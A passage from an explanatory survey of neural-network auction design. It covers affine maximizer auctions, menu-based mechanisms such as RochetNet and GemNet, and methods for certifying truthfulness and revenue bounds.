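| RegretNet (approximately truthful) | 2.339 | 5.541 | 3.426 |

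In the ten-item auction, AMenuNet used a list of only 512 allocations and still beat RegretNet. AMenuNet and the lottery AMA produce the same kind of auction, so the gap between them comes entirely from how well they train. Boosts contributed a good deal, since revenue in the ten-item auction fell to 5.415 when Duan and colleagues fixed them all at zero. In the auction with two bidders and five items, the network also learned a large boost for the allocation that sells nothing, which acts as a reserve price that nobody had to specify.

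The same network can run auctions of different sizes because its number of weights does not depend on the number of bidders or items. In a test where values depended on the descriptions, a network trained on two bidders and five items earned 2.203 with ten items, more than the 2.140 from separate Myerson auctions. With two items it earned only 0.121, less than half of VCG's 0.288. It was still perfectly truthful, so truthfulness alone does not guarantee high revenue.

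### Truthful auctions that are not affine maximizers

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, every truthful rule is an affine maximizer, which might suggest that AMAs are all a designer needs. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) sets out the conditions. There is a finite list of at least three outcomes, and payments are allowed. Each participant may assign any number, positive or negative, to each outcome. The rule picks one outcome without randomness, and every outcome wins for some set of reports.

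Auctions don't meet the condition on values, because a bidder who gets nothing has a value of zero, more items are never worse than fewer, and a bidder usually doesn't care which rival gets the rest. These restrictions leave fewer possible types, so there are fewer lies to rule out and more rules are truthful. Mishra and Sen give an example with three outcomes and values between 0 and 1.

A single-item auction is a simpler example. Suppose the seller compares the first bidder's bid with the square of the second's, awards the item to the bidder with the larger result if that bidder bid more than 0.5, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would have won. Raising a bid never loses a bidder the item, so the auction is truthful, and either bidder can win or the item can go unsold. But the auction is not an AMA, because an AMA compares w₁b₁ + λ₁ with w₂b₂ + λ₂, so the boundary between the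 two bidders' winning regions is always a straight line, and here it is a curve. According to Curry and colleagues, later work shows that in many auction settings, truthful rules that meet some further conditions must be "almost" AMAs.

The restriction can greatly reduce revenue when bidders' values are correlated. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers one item and two bidders whose values always add up to 1. If one bids 0.3, the seller can offer the item to the other at 0.7, which is what it is worth to her. This collects the higher value every time, 0.75 on average, while VCG with a reserve of 1/2 collects only 0.5. A deterministic AMA can't charge this ideal price, which falls as the rival's bid rises, because a winner's price in such an auction can only rise with the rival's bid or stay the same.

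Sun and colleagues also prove that the best deterministic AMA can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal revenue. In their construction, the first bidder's values follow a distribution for which every fixed price between ε and 1 earns an average revenue of ε. The second bidder's value never exceeds ε but reveals the first bidder's value exactly. With ε at 0.001, the first bidder's value averages about eight times the revenue from a fixed price, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

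Their remedy is to charge each bidder an extra payment that depends only on the other bids. A bidder can't influence this payment, so the mechanism remains exactly truthful. It may no longer be individually rational, however, because the extra payment can exceed what an honest bidder gains from the auction. Training penalises such losses but doesn't rule them out. In one test, the total value of each of two items was split randomly between two bidders, so a high value for one bidder suggested a low value for the other. Revenue rose from 0.748 with AMenuNet to 0.853, but in 2% of profiles at least one bidder ended up worse off than if they had not taken part.

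Sun and colleagues fix this by letting any bidder with a loss withdraw after seeing the outcome. A bidder's utility then becomes the larger of zero and what it was before, so honesty is still the best choice, and revenue falls only to 0.826. However, one bidder's report now affects a rival's price more directly, and they warn that this may encourage bidders to collude, which truthfulness does not prevent. For a single item and independent values, they prove that the extra payment adds nothing to what deterministic AMAs can earn.

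### Advertising in generated content

Two other systems from 2026 apply AMAs to advertising, where an allocation is a whole image or feed. In *DiffAuction*, several advertisers' products appear in one generated picture. The platform chooses among 19 layouts that vary the products' prominence, or shows no advertisement. It learns the weights and boosts in advance, so the auction is exactly truthful and individually rational. With two advertisers and independent simulated values for each layout, DiffAuction's revenue was 0.854, against 0.370 for VCG and 0.565 for fixed boosts modelled on Myerson's auction. When values varied smoothly from layout to layout, its lead over the fixed boosts shrank to 5%.

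Advertisers report a value per unit of "click-through intent", a score that language and vision models assign to each product in each layout. The guarantee therefore depends on these scores being correct. An advertiser who knows that the platform underrates a layout would gain by reporting a higher value per unit for that layout.

*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) arranges advertisements and ordinary posts in a social media feed. An advertisement for hiking boots may get more clicks just below a friend's hiking post, so an advertiser could lose by bidding more if the higher bid moved the advertisement away from that post. MIRT's transformer generates a set of candidate feeds without seeing the bids, and the platform runs VCG over that set. In AMA terms, the weights are equal and the value of the ordinary posts acts as a boost, so this mechanism is also exactly truthful. In the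 two earlier neural systems used for comparison, advertisers could gain more than 10% of their utility by lying. In the standard test, MIRT with 256 candidate feeds produced a total value of 32.5, against 31.1 for both earlier systems. It collected 2.76 in payments, against their 2.50 and 3.26, but it is designed for total value rather than revenue.

### Selling to a single buyer

With only one bidder, restricting the mechanism to AMAs loses no revenue. No other bids affect the prices, so each allocation has a fixed price and the AMA is a menu from which the buyer gets the entry best for its reported values. RochetNet, Dütting and colleagues' network for one bidder, learns the entries and prices of such a menu. For two items with uniform values, the optimal menu sells either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86.

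Menus suffice because of a theorem by Jean-Charles Rochet. A mechanism is truthful exactly when an honest buyer's utility is a convex function of its values, one that never curves downwards, and the function's slope in each item's value is the probability of getting that item. Each menu entry gives a utility that is linear in the values, so choosing the best entry gives the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex. Conversely, the maximum of enough linear functions can approximate any convex function as closely as desired. With several bidders, the designer could give each a separate menu with prices that depend on the others' bids, but two bidders might then choose the same item. AMAs avoid such clashes by choosing one allocation for everyone, while GemNet, a later network with more flexible menus, has to remove them.

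A learned menu can also suggest a theorem. In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025) studied a buyer who wants at most one of n items. They ran RochetNet on three small cases with two or three items, and each time the learned auction seemed to offer every item at the same price. This was surprising in the case where the two items' values followed different distributions.

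They then proved it for independent values between 0 and 1 where the probability that item j is worth at most x is x raised to some power αⱼ > 0. If A is the sum of these powers, the seller does best to charge the same price, (A + 1)^(−1/A), for each item. For two items with uniform values, A is 2 and the price is about 0.577. The buyer values at least one item at that price or more with probability 2/3, so expected revenue is about 0.385.

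The proof by Hashimoto and colleagues uses a second optimisation problem, the dual, in which every solution that meets the constraints gives an upper limit on the revenue of any truthful mechanism. They solved the dual approximately for two uniform items, once on a grid and once with neural networks, and the plotted solutions were simple enough to suggest exact formulas. They then checked by hand that these formulas meet the dual's constraints and give a limit equal to the revenue from the single price. This shows that no truthful mechanism can earn more, and the proof does not depend on how well the networks trained.

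A second theorem covers values distributed uniformly between c and c + 1. In this case, one price for everything is optimal if and only if c is at most a certain threshold. The threshold is 1 for two items and about 1.31 for three, and it grows without limit as the number of items increases.

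## How can a trained auction be proved truthful?

AMAs and single-buyer menus are truthful by construction, so they need no check after training. Networks like RegretNet have to be checked, and the available evidence that they are truthful varies greatly in strength.

Searching for profitable lies gives the weakest evidence of truthfulness, because it finds only a lower bound on regret. For RegretFormer, that bound turned out to be far too low. A solver can calculate one bidder's regret at one bid profile exactly, by proving that no lie there gains more than a stated amount. This certificate doesn't prove the auction truthful, because it covers only that profile and truthfulness requires a proof that covers all of them.

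### Exact regret at one profile

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) computed the first certificates for learned auctions by writing a trained network as a mixed-integer program. The unknowns are one bidder's report and every number the network computes from it. The network's weights, the bidder's true values and the other bids are fixed. The solver finds the report that gives the bidder the highest utility, and subtracting the utility of an honest report from that maximum gives the exact regret.

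Most of a network is easy to write this way, because each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. The difficulty lies in the ReLU, a step between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose its input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output y then has to satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

where δ is either 0 or 1. If δ is 1, these inequalities force y to equal x, and if δ is 0, they force y to be zero. Each ReLU thus adds a yes-or-no choice, and the number of combinations can double each time. A ReLU whose input always has the same sign needs no such choice, so Curry and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encourages this. In the running example, it cut the average solve time for the first bidder from 13.9 to 5.8 seconds.

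RegretNet's softmax uses exponentials, which a MIP cannot represent exactly, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. For instance, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. RegretNet also charges a fraction of the reported value, which multiplies unknowns together. One version of the network keeps this rule and needs a slower kind of solver. Another outputs payments directly and is penalized during training for charging more than the reported value. That version is easier to solve, but in the running example it broke individual rationality in 4.6% of profiles, by at most 0.0083.

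For the version that keeps RegretNet's payment rule and uses the extra training term, the first bidder's average certified regret was 0.013, while gradient ascent had found only 0.008. The two averages come from different random profiles, but chance would change them by only about 0.0005. Across all the one-bidder and two-bidder networks, gradient ascent found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret. At a few profiles, the certified regret was close to 0.1.

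The networks' revenue was another sign that they were not truthful. With one bidder and two items, no truthful auction can earn more than about 0.55, but the three networks earned 0.593, 0.569 and 0.568. The excess is a poor measure of regret, however, because the last two networks earned almost the same revenue but had certified regrets of 0.004 and 0.011.

Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 random profiles for each network in these tests, which is enough to estimate average regret but gives little information about the worst case. If a lie greatly benefited a bidder at one profile in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time. A solver could in principle also treat the true values and the other bids as unknowns, but the program would then need a second copy of the network for the honest report and would have to multiply unknown values by unknown probabilities.

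Certificates also take longer to compute with more items. For networks that output payments directly, the average solve time was 3 seconds with three bidders and two items, 59 seconds with three bidders and three items, and 110 seconds with two bidders and three items. An extra item gives the bidder more ways to lie, while an extra bidder only adds bids that stay fixed when that bidder lies.

### Menus that might sell an item twice

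*GEMNET* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) introduced GemNet, which gets part of the proof from its structure. Each bidder has a menu that depends only on the other bids, and gets the entry that is best for its reported values. A lie cannot change the bidder's own menu, so it cannot get the bidder a better entry. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that menus of this kind can describe every truthful auction, so unlike AMAs, they don't rule out the best one.

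The menus can lead two bidders to choose the same item. If both menus offer the first item at 0.5, two bidders who value it at 0.8 will both take it. VCG avoids this because each bidder's price for an item is the other's bid. If the seller instead cut both bidders' shares after a clash, a bidder could gain by lying, because a bidder's report affects the rival's menu and a false one could steer the rival away from the item.

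During training, the loss penalises overselling, which leaves clashes in well under 1% of cases. Wang and colleagues then change the menu prices to remove the rest:

1. Lay a grid over the possible values. In the running example it has 100 × 100 points for each bidder.
2. Fix the rival's bids at one grid point, which also fixes the bidder's menu.
3. For each grid point of the bidder's own values, work out what the rival would choose and which of the bidder's entries would clash with it.
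4. Solve a MIP for the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer an entry without a clash at every one of those points.
5. Repeat for every grid point of the rival's bids.

A solution always exists, because the seller can raise prices until the bidder prefers to take nothing.

Bids between grid points could still clash. Wang and colleagues handle these with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the network's outputs can change as bids change. If neighbouring grid points are ε apart, each value in a bid profile is within ε/2 of its value at the nearest grid point, and the profile uses that point's price changes. Over that distance, a menu entry's probabilities and price can change only slightly, as can the bidder's values. So if an entry without a clash is far enough ahead at the grid point, it stays ahead nearby. A second margin keeps the total probability of selling an item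 slightly below 1 at the grid point, so that it cannot exceed 1 between grid points.

The published proof seems to have a gap, though. It requires the chosen entry to beat every other entry by more than ε at every grid point, even entries that would cause no clash. Suppose a menu offers an item at 0.5. Some grid value lies within ε/2 of 0.5, and a bidder with that value is almost indifferent between buying and not buying, so neither choice wins by more than ε. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover profiles near the values where bidders switch entries. Bidders still have no reason to lie as long as the seller honours both menus, but the gap leaves open whether the seller always can.

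On the running example, the results table in Wang and colleagues' article gives revenue of 0.878 for GemNet and 0.863 for AMenuNet. The article's text instead gives 0.8979 for GemNet, which cannot be right because it exceeds the limit of 0.892 for a truthful auction. Jiang and colleagues, who also built GemNet, report about 0.876. In a simpler auction where each value is either 3 or 7, GemNet earned the optimal 12.74 and AMenuNet earned 10.29.

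Computing the price changes takes a long time. In the running example, the plain method solves 10,000 programs averaging 2.7 hours each, or about three years in total. Wang and colleagues skip menus that already work and ignore entries that no bidder would choose, among other shortcuts, which leaves 3,527 programs of about a second each. But the method needs a grid point for every combination of the other bidders' values. At the same resolution, a third item would raise the number of grid points from 10,000 to a million, and a third bidder would raise it to 100 million. Menus for a single buyer can cover many more items because no other bidder can choose the same ones. *BUNDLEFLOW* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) learned truthful menus for one buyer and up to 150 items, even where a bundle is worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

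### Checking every bid for a single item

With only one item, a solver can check all profiles without a grid, because Myerson's result reduces truthfulness to a monotone allocation rule with the right payments. Guo and colleagues applied this result to bidders whose values are correlated. Selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as Myerson's auction does, can violate monotonicity in this setting, because a bidder who raises her bid also changes what the seller infers about her rivals, and their virtual values may rise above hers. With three or more correlated bidders, even approximating the best deterministic truthful auction is NP-hard.

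Guo and colleagues train a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, to imitate this flawed rule. The network is too small to reproduce the rule's fine detail, where most of the violations occur, so it is often monotone.

A mixed-integer program (MIP) then checks whether the rule is monotone. The program contains two copies of the network with the same rival bids, but bidder i bids b in one copy and a higher amount b′ in the other. The solver maximizes the difference between b and b′ over all bids where i wins with b but loses with b′. If the largest difference is zero for every bidder and every way of losing, the rule is monotone. All the bids are variables in the program, so the result holds for every bid profile.

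If the check fails, the solver has found a counterexample, and further training can penalise it. If that doesn't help, the seller can repair the rule during the auction. After bidding, another MIP finds the highest bid at which the apparent winner would have lost, and she keeps the item only if she bid more than that. This threshold depends only on the other bids, so she cannot influence it. The seller then calculates the payment from the repaired allocation rule and can also raise the price if that would increase expected revenue under the prior.

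The same check works for a RegretNet that sells one item. After training, Guo and colleagues discard its payment network, verify the allocation network and recompute the payments. The table shows how far average revenue fell short of an upper bound, which is what the flawed rule would earn if everyone bid honestly. Truthful auctions generally cannot reach this bound, so the shortfall from the best truthful auction is smaller.

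| Bidders | Small network | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, the verified RegretNet earned less than a simple second-price auction. It may have needed more training, since Guo and colleagues gave it the same 20,000 steps as the smaller network. It also learned from samples alone, while training the smaller network requires the exact distribution. Verifying the five-bidder RegretNets took 21 to 100 minutes.

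Most of the small networks needed no repair. But for one distribution that Guo and colleagues designed to mislead the method, 100 training runs without counterexamples or repair each earned at most 0.452. Using both earned 0.463, and the upper bound was 0.468.

The network's revenue depends on the prior, although the proof of truthfulness does not. Guo and colleagues built a distribution from 13 eBay auctions in which the same two people bid against each other, and used it for both training and testing. The network earned 0.537, compared with 0.421 for the second-price auction. Because the training and test data came from the same 13 auctions, a seller could easily earn less from new ones.

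### Converting approximate truthfulness into exact truthfulness

General methods can convert an approximately BIC mechanism into an exactly BIC one. Wang and colleagues describe one that Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg published in 2012. Each bidder first competes for a stand-in type in a VCG auction against imaginary copies of itself, whose types are drawn from the prior. The original mechanism then runs on the stand-ins that the real bidders won, and each bidder receives what its stand-in receives. A bidder who would have gained by posing as another type can now get a better stand-in by being honest. In 2021, Conitzer and three colleagues published a conversion that makes RegretNet exactly BIC when types are uniform and independent.

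Both conversions guarantee only BIC, which is weaker than DSIC. In 2024, Wang and colleagues described it as an open question whether RegretNet's low average regret could be converted into DSIC. GemNet's price changes and Guo and colleagues' repair are both meant to achieve DSIC, but GemNet needs menus that don't depend on the bidder's own bid, and the repair works only where truthfulness reduces to monotonicity.

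### A certificate for revenue

A truthful auction can still earn very little, so a seller also wants to know how much more a better one could earn. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a method for certifying an upper limit on the revenue that any truthful and individually rational auction can earn. It starts from the linear program that Conitzer and Sandholm's tabular method would solve on a grid of values.

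Each inequality in that program requires that a bidder of type v gain nothing by reporting v′. Jiang and colleagues give it a weight λ(v → v′) of zero or more. In a truthful auction, honest utility minus lying utility is never negative, so adding these differences to the revenue, each multiplied by its weight, can only raise the total. The payments cancel out of the total if every type satisfies

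weight going out = probability of the type + weight coming in

where some of the outgoing weight goes to the option of staying out of the auction. What remains is the average virtual value of the items sold. For a bidder of type v, the virtual value of an item is

Φ(v) = v − (1/f(v)) Σ λ(v′ → v)(v′ − v)

In the formula, v and v′ are the two types' values for that item, f is the probability of the profile, and the sum runs over all types v′ that might pose as v. The best possible allocation gives each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if it is positive, so the average of those highest values is an upper bound on revenue. For a single item, Myerson's virtual value is the special case in which each type passes all its weight to the next value down.

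Any weights that balance give a valid limit, and a neural network is trained to find weights that make this limit low. The network outputs the proportions in which each type passes on its weight, and solving a set of linear equations then gives weights that balance. A badly trained network gives a limit that is too high but never too low.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, for uniform values, the limit computed on the grid also holds for the continuous auction. In the running example, the limit falls from 0.944 with ten values per item to 0.892 with fifty, which is 1.8% above GemNet's revenue. Much of that gap may come from the method itself. With one bidder, two items and fifty values per item, the method gives a limit of 0.558, which is 1.6% above the known optimum of 0.549. With 200 values, the limit falls to 0.552. For other distributions, the limit needs a correction that is large on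 coarse grids.

An auction that earns more than the limit cannot be truthful, but earning less does not prove that it is. Wang and colleagues list revenue of 0.908 for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, which is above the limit. RegretNet's original 0.878 is below it, but so is the revenue of many auctions that reward lying.

More items are a problem here too, because the network has to output a proportion for every pair of types. With fifty values per item, a bidder has 2,500 types for two items and 125,000 for three.

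### What the proofs assume about bidders

The multi-item certificates assume that bidders have simple preferences. Curry and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues require a bundle to be worth the sum of its items, and GemNet also allows bidders who want only one item. A bidder who values two items only as a pair cannot report this preference, so the proof doesn't apply to her. Jiang and colleagues' revenue limit also requires the bidders' types to be independent.

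When an auction uses lotteries, a proof that it is truthful also assumes that bidders care only about their average gain. A bidder who dislikes risk might lie to get an item for certain, even if an honest report would give her a lottery that is better on average.

All of these proofs also cover only one bidder lying at a time. In a VCG auction where two bidders value an item at 0.8 and 0.3, neither can gain by lying alone. But if the second bidder agrees to bid zero, the first pays 0.3 less, and the two can split the savings.
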